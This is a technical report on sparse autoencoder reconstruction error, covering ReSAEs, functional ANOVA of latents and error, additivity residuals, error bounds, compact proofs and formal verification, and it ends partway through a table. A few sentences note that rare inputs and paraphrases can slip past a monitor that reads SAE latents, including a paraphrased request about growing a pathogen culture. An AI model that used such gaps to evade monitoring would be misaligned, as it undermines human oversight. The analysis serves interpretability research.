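Because the residual stream carries information forward, SAEs trained separately on several layers use some of their latents to represent the same information repeatedly. ReSAE, short for residualized SAE, avoids this by first predicting each selected layer's activation $h^{(m+1)}$ from the previous one with a matrix $A_m$ and a constant $c_m$. The SAE then trains only on what this prediction misses:

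$$r^{(m+1)}=h^{(m+1)}-\left(A_m h^{(m)}+c_m\right)$$

Here $r$ is the SAE's input, not its reconstruction error. The method reconstructs the full activation by applying the same matrix to the reconstruction of the earlier layer and adding the SAE's output.

Depending on the number of active latents, ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90% of the variance on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, and ReSAEs explained 78% to 86%. Poduval and colleagues then replaced all four layers with reconstructions in two ways. When every SAE received the original activations, the ReSAEs gave a lower loss at every sparsity level, reaching 2.398 with 320 active latents, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. When each SAE received activations that the earlier replacements had already changed, the ordinary SAEs were better with very few active latents, and the ReSAEs were better with 160 or 320.

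ReSAEs had a larger advantage in the second test on Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the spacing between layers, and ReSAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. Even the smallest increase is severe, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half.

These results show that explained variance is an unreliable guide to which SAEs best preserve behaviour. Poduval and colleagues interpret them as evidence that ReSAEs focus on the parts of the activation that matter for later computation, but the experiments support this less directly. In the first test, each replacement overwrites the entire residual stream, so only the reconstruction at the last of the four layers can affect the output. If the explained variance is averaged over all four layers, it does not describe the same reconstruction as the behavioural measurement.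 In the second test, ReSAEs have another advantage because they subtract the predictable consequences of earlier replacements, which keeps each SAE's input closer to its training data. This could improve the model's predictions even if the reconstruction errors mattered just as much for later computation.

On Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs usually did better than ReSAEs at removing a misleading attribute by ablating latents without damaging other information.

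Poduval and colleagues also checked whether the damage from several replacements adds up. They took the loss increase from replacing all the layers together and subtracted the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, the difference was strongly negative, especially with few active latents, so the joint damage was much smaller than the sum. This could happen if the SAEs at different layers lose the same information. Suppose two layers both carry a fact that their SAEs miss. Replacing either layer alone raises the loss by 0.2, and so does replacing both, but the separate increases add up to 0.4. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents, the difference was much closer to zero. Adding up single-layer tests of ordinary SAEs can therefore greatly overstate how much of a model's performance depends on the SAEs' errors.

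## Does functional ANOVA carry over to sparse autoencoder features?

Removing the reconstruction error shows how much the later layers depend on it overall, but not whether the error acts on its own or changes what the latents do. Functional ANOVA separates these two effects for the inputs of a tabular model. One could try the same with an SAE by treating the latents as inputs and the error as one more input.

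Take one layer and one token, and let $G$ be the rest of the model, which turns the activation into a single number such as a logit difference. (The activations of other tokens matter too, but leaving them out keeps the notation simple.) The activation is the reconstruction plus the error $e$, so the output is

$$F(z,e)=G\Bigl(b_{dec}+\sum_i z_i d_i+e\Bigr)$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. The functional ANOVA of $F$ then has four parts:

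$$F(z,e)=f_0+f_Z(z)+f_E(e)+f_{ZE}(z,e)$$

The second part contains the effects of the latents, including their interactions with each other. The third is the effect of the error, and the last contains all interactions between latents and error. This decomposition was constructed for this report and is not a published method.

The closest precedent is *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, which scores an image against a list of named concepts, predicts the class from these scores with boosted trees, and decomposes the trees with TreeHFD. The method has no error term, and its target is the probability of a class given the scores, which averages over everything else in the image.

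### An average effect that never occurs

Suppose the output is $y=z+ze$, where $z$ is 0 or 1, $e$ is −1 or +1, and the two are independent and equally likely to take either value. A single neuron that computes $\max(0,\,2z+e-1)$ behaves this way, so nothing about the example is exotic:

| | $e=-1$ | $e=+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z=1$ | 0 | 2 |

This is the hospital alert with its output doubled, and its functional ANOVA is

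$$y=\tfrac12+\left(z-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12e+\left(z-\tfrac12\right)e$$

The latent, the error and their interaction each have a variance of 1/4, one third of the total. Turning the latent on adds $1+e$ to the output, which averages 1 but is either 0 or 2 on any given input. So the contribution claim "the latent alone accounts for a third of the variance" is true, but the effect claim "the latent raises the output by 1" is false for every input.

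An experimenter who removes the error would not notice the problem. When $e=0$, the neuron's output is exactly $z$, and the latent adds 1 every time, which never happens in the unmodified model. Holding the error at its recorded value gives the correct 0 or 2 for each input, but reporting only the average gives 1 again.

A related framework also fails to detect the interaction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines two errors for explanations built on an autoencoder. The fidelity error is the typical distance between the model's output and its output when it runs on the reconstruction. The additivity error is the typical distance between the output on the reconstruction and the sum of the concepts' individual contributions. In the example, the additivity error is 0 and the fidelity error is $\sqrt{0.5}$,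 or about 0.71. The model $y=z+0.71e$ has the same two scores, even though its latent always adds 1. The scores match because the fidelity error measures the reconstruction error's total effect on the output, without separating the effect it has alone from the effect it has through the latents.

### Latents and error come from the same activation

The example assumed that $z$ and $e$ are independent. In a real SAE, the activation determines both, which can violate the condition that makes the functional ANOVA decomposition unique.

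Suppose an SAE makes a latent 10% too small. If a feature has strength $a$ and nothing else varies along its direction, the latent is $0.9a$ and the error along that direction is $0.1a$, so the error is always one ninth of the latent. If the model's output is $a$, we can write it as the latent plus the error, as 10/9 of the latent, or as ten times the error. These versions attribute 90%, 100% and 0% of the output to the latent, respectively. After centering, all three satisfy the conditions, as in the example of a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

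Real errors contain much more than shrinkage, so the dependence is rarely this simple. But an error vector has thousands of entries, and almost no two tokens have the same vector. Within a dataset, the error therefore identifies the token, which determines the value of every latent. We can't separate $f_Z$ from $f_E$ using only the recorded outputs unless we assume something about how smooth these functions are.

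TopK SAEs have a problem even without the error. If exactly $K$ latents are active on every token, the state of all the others reveals whether a given latent is active. Il Idrissi and colleagues rule out such overlaps in their uniqueness theorem, and here one can see why. Let $a_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which it is active. Both the $a_i$ and the $p_i$ add up to $K$, so for any number $c$

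$$\sum_i c\,(a_i-p_i)=c\,(K-K)=0$$

Adding $c(a_i-p_i)$ to every latent's main effect changes no prediction, and each main effect still averages to zero. So the data can't determine whether a particular latent adds 0.1 or 5 to the output when it is active. At best, they determine how much more one latent adds than another.

A third difficulty is that many combinations of latents never occur. Bénard's version of the uniqueness theorem requires a positive density everywhere, and sparse codes are far from meeting that condition. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues has 16 million latents, which form about 128 trillion pairs. A token with 32 active latents contains 496 pairs. Even if no pair repeated, it would take about 260 billion tokens to see each pair once.

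If two binary latents are never active together, a constant and two main effects can fit the other three combinations exactly. The decomposition then contains no interaction, which is correct for ordinary text but doesn't show what the model would do if a researcher steered it with both latents at once.

### Independent resampling

The obvious repair is to make the inputs independent by force, by combining the latents from one token with the error from another. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three ways to handle the inputs outside the term of interest. Applied to the reconstruction error, they are:

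- **Baseline:** set the error to a fixed value, such as zero.
- **Marginal:** average over errors from all tokens, whatever their latents.
- **Conditional:** average over the errors that occur with the given latents.

The choice matters as soon as latents and errors are correlated. In the example, let $e=+1$ on 80% of the inputs where the latent is active and on 20% of the others. The baseline and marginal versions still give the latent an average effect of 1. The conditional version gives 1.6, because it compares inputs that also differ in their errors, and so credits the latent with part of what the error does. (Hoeffding's formula uses the same conditional averages, which is why it fails for dependent inputs.)

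The marginal version gives a unique answer, but it can describe a model that nobody uses. Suppose the error is always −1 when the latent is active and always +1 when it is not. Then the output is always 0 on real inputs. Shuffling the errors brings back the four equally likely combinations, one of which has an output of 2. The analyst would report that the latent has an average effect of 1 and explains a third of the variance, although the output never varies on real inputs.

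The same problem arises when shuffling the values in a table, which can create rows that place districts in the Pacific. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that importance scores based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed for this reason. Their alternatives include knockoffs, synthetic stand-ins that preserve a variable's dependence on the others. Using knockoffs for an SAE would require a good model of which errors occur with which latents, in thousands of dimensions.

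Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason why mixtures leave the range of real activations. Suppose all activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that nearly every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates has some mixtures that fall outside it. They also measured how far activations altered by several common methods are from natural ones. SAE reconstructions differed from natural activations more than natural activations differ from each other, so setting the error to zero has this problem too.

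Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that stay inactive on natural inputs. They add that the classification depends on the claim. The shuffled output of 2 is pernicious for a claim about how the model works on real text, but relevant to a claim about what the model could be made to do.

### The variables depend on the dictionary

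For a hospital alert, everyone agrees that fever and pulse are the inputs. SAE latents are learned, and functional ANOVA takes them as given. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. This is a pure interaction with no main effects. Now describe the same activations with $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$, which are also independent standard normal variables. The output becomes

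$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12v^2$$

and the interaction is gone. Both decompositions are unique, but one puts all the variance in the interaction and the other puts none there.

SAEs do vary in this way between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. If one dictionary captures something that another misses, it moves between $e$ and $z$, so the error is also a different variable in each run.

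*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "identifiable" to describe the dictionary itself. An SAE is identifiable in this sense if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign. Functional ANOVA can't guarantee this agreement between runs, because it makes the terms unique only after someone has chosen the variables.

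The instability may matter less for the main effects than one would expect from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable latent has little impact. The unstable latents also concentrate in subspaces that do reappear, though runs differ in how they divide them. Treating such a subspace as a single variable in the decomposition would make its effect independent of how a particular run divided it, but the variable would be harder to interpret.

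### Measuring how latents combine

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, avoid most of these difficulties by decomposing something smaller, the effect of changing several latents at once on a single prompt. They ask whether this effect equals the sum of the effects of changing each latent alone.

For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They keep a random subset $S$ of these and subtract the contributions $z_id_i$ of the others from the activation. Everything else stays fixed, including the latents outside these 16 and the reconstruction error, so keeping all 16 reproduces the original activation exactly. They then run the later layers and record a number $g(S)$, such as the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect verb form.

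Each latent is now a switch, and an independent coin flip decides whether it is on. The inputs to $g$ are therefore 16 independent yes-or-no variables, and all $2^{16}=65{,}536$ combinations are equally likely. Functional ANOVA applies without reservations. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of order $r$ is

$$\text{SAR}_r=\frac{E\bigl[(g(S)-g_r(S))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}$$

where $g_r$ is the best approximation to $g$ whose terms each involve at most $r$ latents. Ma and colleagues prove that this equals the share of the variance in interactions between more than $r$ latents. $\text{SAR}_1$ is 0 if individual effects simply add up, and it would be 1/3 for the hospital alert. (The residual here is what a sum of effects misses in the output, not the SAE's reconstruction error.)

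In practice, the SAR estimate uses 384 subsets per prompt, 256 to fit the approximation and 128 to measure its error. The estimate therefore includes some fitting error as well as real interactions.

#### Individual effects and pairs

The main experiments cover three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six simple behaviours, such as copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject. The median $\text{SAR}_1$ in each of these 18 settings lies between 0.015 and 0.082, so individual effects explain more than 90% of the variance. Adding pairwise effects improved the predicted ranking of held-out subsets in all of them, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

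$\text{SAR}_1$ usually fell towards the end of the network. For name copying in Mistral-7B, for example, it fell from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. Later layers have less nonlinear computation after them, so this fits the paper's theorem that there are no interactions if the remaining layers are affine (a linear function plus a constant) over the tested activations. Halving the size of the removed contributions also lowered $\text{SAR}_1$ in eight of nine settings, as expected, since a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance.

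Ma and colleagues also compared the latents with random rotations of the same 16 contributions, which span the same space and have the same sum. The latents had a lower $\text{SAR}_1$ than the rotations in all 18 settings. In Mistral-7B, the gap was large for verb agreement (0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations) and negligible for comparing numbers (0.065 and 0.066).

The rotations are weak evidence for an identity claim, because differences in the size of the latents' contributions could produce the same gap. If only one latent makes a sizeable contribution, the output depends only on whether that latent is on, and $\text{SAR}_1$ is zero however nonlinear the later layers are. A rotation might split that contribution into pieces of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the same nonlinearity would then appear as interactions between the pieces. Comparison with random rotations is also a much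 weaker test than comparison with a second trained dictionary.

#### Steering with several latents

Individual effects were far less sufficient in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 published SAE directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each with its own layer and strength, and added random combinations of them while the model answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The outcome was accuracy on 1,400 questions from 14 subjects. They fitted the approximations on 512 combinations and tested them on another 512:

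| Approximation | Estimated SAR | Rank correlation | Ordering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.144 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.061 |

The ordering error measures how often the approximation ranks two combinations in the wrong order, with more weight when their true outcomes differ a lot. Someone who chose a combination by adding up individual effects would often choose badly, and including pairwise effects recovers much of the loss.

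The exact values are less certain. With 16 directions but only 384 sampled combinations, the first estimate was 0.78 instead of 0.64. Within single subjects, adding pairs raised the estimated SAR in 5 of 14 cases, most clearly in law, where it went from 0.77 to 0.93. Adding terms to an approximation can't raise the true value, so these increases come from estimation error. The model with pairs has 137 coefficients, and they are fitted to accuracy scores that are noisy because each subject has only 100 questions.

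#### SAR and reconstruction quality

A good reconstruction did not imply that effects add up predictably. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements per behaviour. For each they computed the sign error, which is the share of held-out subsets for which the approximation predicts a change in the wrong direction. These are its rank correlations with the two measures:

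| Behaviour | FVU | $\text{SAR}_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Identifying the indirect object | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The difference is real, but the experiment's design produces part of it. The estimated $\text{SAR}_1$ and the sign error should be related because both come from predictions for the same held-out subsets, whereas the FVU measures the size of an error that the experiment holds fixed. The results are good evidence that a low FVU doesn't make joint effects predictable, but they don't show that the reconstruction error is unimportant for behaviour.

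For the same reason, SAR can't detect interactions between latents and error. In the example $y=z+ze$, an input with $e=+1$ gives $g=2z$, which is additive. An input with $e=-1$ gives $g=0$, for which the paper defines SAR as zero. SAR is therefore zero on every input, even though the interaction accounts for a third of the variance across inputs.

### Which parts are theorems

The mathematics of functional ANOVA transfers in full wherever the analyst controls the inputs. What changes is the population that the result describes:

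| Inputs | Unique terms? | What the terms describe |
|---|---|---|
| Latents and errors as they occur | Not guaranteed, and not with exactly $K$ active latents | Real activations |
| Latents and errors resampled independently | Yes | Mixtures that the model may never produce |
| Switches for chosen latents, error fixed | Yes | Joint effects of those latents on one prompt |
| Switches for chosen latents and for the error | Yes | The same, plus interactions with the error |

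The result for affine layers also transfers, and it holds for any distribution. The error is one more term in the sum that forms the activation, so if the later layers are affine over all the relevant combinations, no latent can interact with the error. Each latent then has the same effect whether or not the error is removed.

Any statement about $f_{ZE}$ on natural text remains a diagnostic. Based on the last row of the table, this report again proposes its own, which takes little compute. It gives the reconstruction error its own switch alongside the latents, and measures each latent's effect with the error present and with it removed. In the example, on some inputs the latent's effect is 2 with the error and 1 without it, and on the others it is 0 with the error and 1 without it. The difference in each case reveals the interaction that SAR misses.

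Removing the error moves the model away from its natural activations, so a large difference could come from a pathway that ordinary text never activates. A small difference is also inconclusive, because the error is a sum of many components, and their opposing effects can cancel when all of them are removed together.

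## How can one bound what a residual hides?

Removing an SAE's reconstruction error tests one change on the inputs a researcher has. A bound also covers cases nobody has tested, for example by guaranteeing that the error can't change the output by more than a certain amount. Such a guarantee requires information about the inputs, or about what the later layers do with the error, in addition to the error's average size.

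### What an average error permits

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 100 and an SAE has an FVU of 0.05. The mean squared error is then 5, but this doesn't determine how the error is spread. The SAE might lose a little in every direction, or it might completely lose one direction with a variance of 5 and reconstruct everything else perfectly.

A direction with a variance of 5 can matter a great deal. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, so if the total variance is 100, the average direction has a variance of 100/768, or about 0.13, and the lost direction has about 38 times as much. If the lost direction records a yes-or-no property that holds half of the time, its two values are $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, apart. The FVU rules out the complete loss of any direction with a variance above 5, but when one direction dominates the total variance, this threshold may exceed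 the variance of every other direction.

The average over inputs leaves a similar gap. Suppose that the mean squared error is 0.05, and that a certain kind of input makes up 1 in 10,000 tokens. If the SAE reconstructs everything else perfectly, each of these inputs can have a squared error of 500, because 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05. This is the extreme case of Markov's inequality, which limits how common large errors can be:

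$$P\left(\|e\|^2\ge t\right)\le\frac{E\|e\|^2}{t}$$

Testing on random text may miss rare inputs for which the SAE's residual hides something important. If such inputs appear about once per 10,000 tokens, a sample of 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 30,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including one. Their rarity also offers little protection against someone trying to evade a monitor that reads the SAE's latents, because that person would search for these inputs.

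### From reconstruction error to output error

Kůr and colleagues connect the reconstruction error to the model's output with a chain of two inequalities:

$$\text{MCE}\;\le\;\text{FE}\;\le\;L\cdot\text{RE}$$

- RE is the root mean squared length of the reconstruction error.
- FE is the fidelity error, the root mean squared change in the output when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
- MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest error anyone could achieve by predicting the model's output from the latents, using any function at all.
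- $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the later layers. If the activation changes by a distance $s$, the output changes by at most $Ls$.

The first inequality holds because decoding the latents and running the later layers is one way to predict the output from the latents. The best way can't be worse than this one. For the second, write $g$ for the later layers, $z$ for the activation and $\hat z$ for its reconstruction. The definition of $L$ gives, for every input,

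$$\|g(z)-g(\hat z)\|\le L\,\|z-\hat z\|$$

Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root turns the left side into FE and the right side into $L\cdot\text{RE}$.

Suppose the activation has two entries and the output is $3z_1+4z_2$. The output changes fastest along the direction (3, 4), so $L=\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Let $z_2$ be 0.2 when $z_1$ is positive and −0.2 when $z_1$ is negative, and let an SAE reproduce $z_1$ exactly but always return 0 for $z_2$. Then RE is 0.2, and the output is off by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 every time. But $z_1$ determines $z_2$, so MCE is zero. The chain is therefore 0 ≤ 0.8 ≤ 5 × 0.2 = 1.

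A small MCE therefore supports only a presence claim, that the latents contain enough information to predict the output. A sufficiency claim needs a small FE, which the right-hand side can guarantee if $L$ is known and not too large. FE is still an average over inputs, so it too can hide large errors on rare ones. The inequality for single inputs avoids this problem, so someone who records the error on a particular input can bound its effect there.

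#### How loose the bound is

Kůr and colleagues tested the chain on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five ways of extracting between 5 and 50 concepts. They chose two places near the end of the network where the remaining computation is affine, so they could calculate $L$ exactly. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of the bound one stage earlier.

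The bound assumes that the whole error points in the direction that most affects the output, but the actual errors were spread over many directions. At the earlier stage, the network also averages over 49 positions in the image, and errors at different positions partly cancelled. The left-hand inequality was tighter. The best replacement Kůr and colleagues could train for the later layers reduced the error by at most about 9%.

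A factor of four or ten would be tolerable, but $L$ is harder to determine for most SAEs, which sit in the middle of a language model. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid $L$, but often one that is far too large. If each of 12 remaining layers can at most double a difference, the product is 4,096, and the bound allows a reconstruction error of length 0.1 to change the output by about 410. For standard attention, no single constant works for all activations, because its sensitivity grows with their size, so one first has to restrict them to a bounded region.

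#### A bound for contributions

Contribution claims have a second source of error, because the individual contributions of the latents may not add up to the output. Kůr and colleagues bound this additivity error by

$$M\sqrt{E\|C(x)\|^4}$$

where $C(x)$ is the vector of latents and $M$ limits the curvature of the decoder and later layers combined, that is, how fast their slope can change. The proof compares the output with a straight-line approximation. Curvature can move the output away from the line by at most $\tfrac M2\|C(x)\|^2$, and it can move the separate contributions away from it by at most the same amount in total.

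For the product $v_1v_2$, $M$ is 1. When both latents are 1, the output is 1 and the bound is 2. Adding each latent alone to a baseline of zero gives two contributions of 0, so their sum is 1 too low. Removing each latent alone from the full input gives two contributions of 1, so their sum is 1 too high.

When the decoder and the later layers are affine, $M$ is zero and the contributions add up exactly. This held in the ResNet-50 experiments for the four methods with affine decoders. The fifth method had a nonlinear decoder, and the resulting bound on the total error of its contributions was between 1,700 and 2,800, which is several hundred times the actual error and too loose to support any claim about contributions.

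### Equal errors, different losses

Two SAEs with the same error and the same sparsity can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which are probes fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights).

The proof needs only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two reconstructions of them:

| | First activation (1, 0) | Second activation (0, 1) | Total squared error |
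|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 |

Both reconstructions use one active latent per activation. We then fit a probe to a label that is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. An activation of length $t$ along its own axis gets the prediction $t^2/(t^2+2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$, the prediction for the first activation is 0.5 using the original activations or reconstruction B, but 0.69 using reconstruction A. For the opposite label, A preserves the prediction and B distorts it.

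An SAE can even lose a variable completely. If activations take the four values (±1, ±1) equally often, one SAE could keep only the first number and another only the second. Each would have an FVU of one half with a single active latent. A probe for the number that an SAE dropped would do no better than chance.

A small enough reconstruction error protects every readout. Deshpande uses the reconstruction error, the penalty and the size of the activations to derive an upper limit on the distortion. In the example with two activations, this limit is 1.56, about 42 times the actual squared distortion of 0.037.

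#### Training for readouts

The proposed remedy adds a term to the SAE's training loss. For each batch, this term compares the predictions of ridge probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructions. The probes' labels can be random or come from a family of tasks that the researcher wants to protect.

Under squared error, losing a direction with ten times as much signal adds ten times as much error. For readouts, the added distortion levels off once a probe can read the direction easily. With a suitable penalty, losing a direction of strength 100 adds 0.98 and losing one of strength 10 adds 0.83. The stronger direction still matters more, so if only the number of directions were limited, random labels wouldn't change which ones are kept. Declaring a family of tasks can change how the directions rank. In an artificial dataset, doing so reduced the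 distortion of that family's readouts by 25%, with no measurable loss in reconstruction.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small, using random labels. The new term reduced readout distortion by 10.6 to 11.4%, and reconstruction error was also slightly lower. About two thirds of random readouts clearly improved, but about 9% clearly got worse.

Other measures gave mixed results. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into the model, the KL divergence from its original predictions on ordinary text fell by 1 to 3%, but accuracy on a task of identifying the right name in a sentence also fell, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. In a pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes restricted to five latents also did slightly worse. A new probe is fitted to each reconstruction, while the model's later layers stay fixed, so preserving readouts protects presence claims more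 than sufficiency claims.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The bounds so far limit the damage from the residual without using the content of the explanation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the explanation itself to prove that a model performs well. The models are one-layer transformers without MLP layers, whose task is to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 151 trained models had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

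One can prove this accuracy by running the model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. This proof requires no understanding of how the model works, but its length grows so quickly with the number of inputs that it is useless for a real language model. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

Gross and colleagues found that attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in a number's value, and that the model then copies the number it attends to. To turn this into a proof, they wrote a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from a model's weights, and proved that the bound holds for any weights.

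Where the explanation is silent, the program assumes the worst. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". Instead of zero or an average, each unexplained component gets whichever value hurts accuracy most. Here are some of the 102 proof strategies they tried:

| What the proof does | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Separates the paths through the model and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
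| Also uses the finding that attention grows with the number | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also simplifies the direct path from the last number to the output, with a careful bound on the remainder | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| Makes the same simplification, with a crude bound on the remainder | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows simplify the direct path in the same way, and the difference between them comes entirely from how each treats what the simplification leaves out.

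Proofs also give tighter bounds when the explanations behind them are more accurate. Several proof strategies replace the attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose scores followed this pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations from any method, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter or the bound tighter.

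#### Why small errors compound

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover terms with no pattern that anyone can describe. Suppose 100 such terms each add 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically around 1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all the signs matching, which would make the total 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the model is almost always right, but the proof fails.

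Worst-case error bounds get looser when matrices are multiplied. The attention scores in these models come from a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes that product extremely well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices, which makes the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why errors in a network don't accumulate.

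One can estimate what happens typically, rather than guarantee the worst case, by treating leftover terms as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights, and gets better estimates than running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Such an estimate is not a bound, because training could introduce relationships between the leftover terms that the estimate would miss.

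### From toy models to language models

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one sparse code. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$ and $K_l$ is that layer's Lipschitz constant, then

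$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\text{(new error at layer } l)$$

If $K_l=2$ and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound reaches 102 after ten layers. In the experiments, the bounds were also vacuous for a whole model, though not for a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

Part of the new error arises because several latents can affect the same neuron, and the proof keeps only the dominant one and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent accounts for 30% of a neuron's total input from latents. A training penalty on the other latents raised this share to 80%, but reconstruction loss rose by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

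The paper also describes earlier follow-up work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn group operations, which generalise arithmetic. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But in 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi still listed informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem.

#### Checking a region instead of every input

Other researchers use neural network verifiers, programs that prove statements about every point in a region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies them to circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a task. Its guarantees can cover a continuous range of inputs, or a continuous range of values for the components outside the circuit. The second kind addresses the residual, because the circuit has to work for any values the unexplained components take within that range.

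Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify SAEs and transcoders for language models. They start from a sentence and its paraphrases, and construct a region that contains the resulting activations at one layer. They then bound $\delta$, the largest reconstruction error in any coordinate anywhere in the region. The verifier gives an upper bound on $\delta$, and a search for points with large errors gives a lower bound.

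For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the upper bound was typically below 1. This is not very reassuring, since the paraphrases changed the activations themselves by similar amounts. Both bounds rose at later layers, so the larger errors are real and not just a weakness of the verifier. Using the verifier during training reduced the upper bound for an SAE at layer 6 by about 90%.

Small errors across a region still don't guarantee a stable explanation. Of the 20 strongest latents for a sentence, the retrained SAE provably kept only two or three under all the changes in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. In another example, the latents for a sentence about growing a pathogen culture were about pathogens, but those for a paraphrase were about workplace culture. Someone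 screening requests by reading the latents would have let the paraphrase through.

The guarantees also hold only inside the region. Ladner and Althoff build the region from activations observed at that layer, because their verifier can't yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model. For the layer-6 SAE, the region would have to be about five times larger to connect with a proof for the layer before it.

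### Attacks as bounds from the other side

A proof gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage from the residual, and an attack gives a lower bound. The closer the two bounds are, the more precisely the worst case is known. For most large models only the attack is feasible, but it can still refute a claim that something is absent.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make such claims precise enough to attack. They split the weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token, 205 on average. The rest should be removable, and so should the method's residual, which is the part of the weights that the pieces don't add up to.

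A researcher must be able to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces in any combination without changing the output. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a researcher who always removes them together would conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone changes the logit by 5. The same cancellation can make a whole reconstruction error look harmless.

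Under random removals, the decomposition does fairly well. The model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84 when random fractions of the unimportant pieces are missing, and to 2.94 when all of them are. Bushnaq and colleagues then used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
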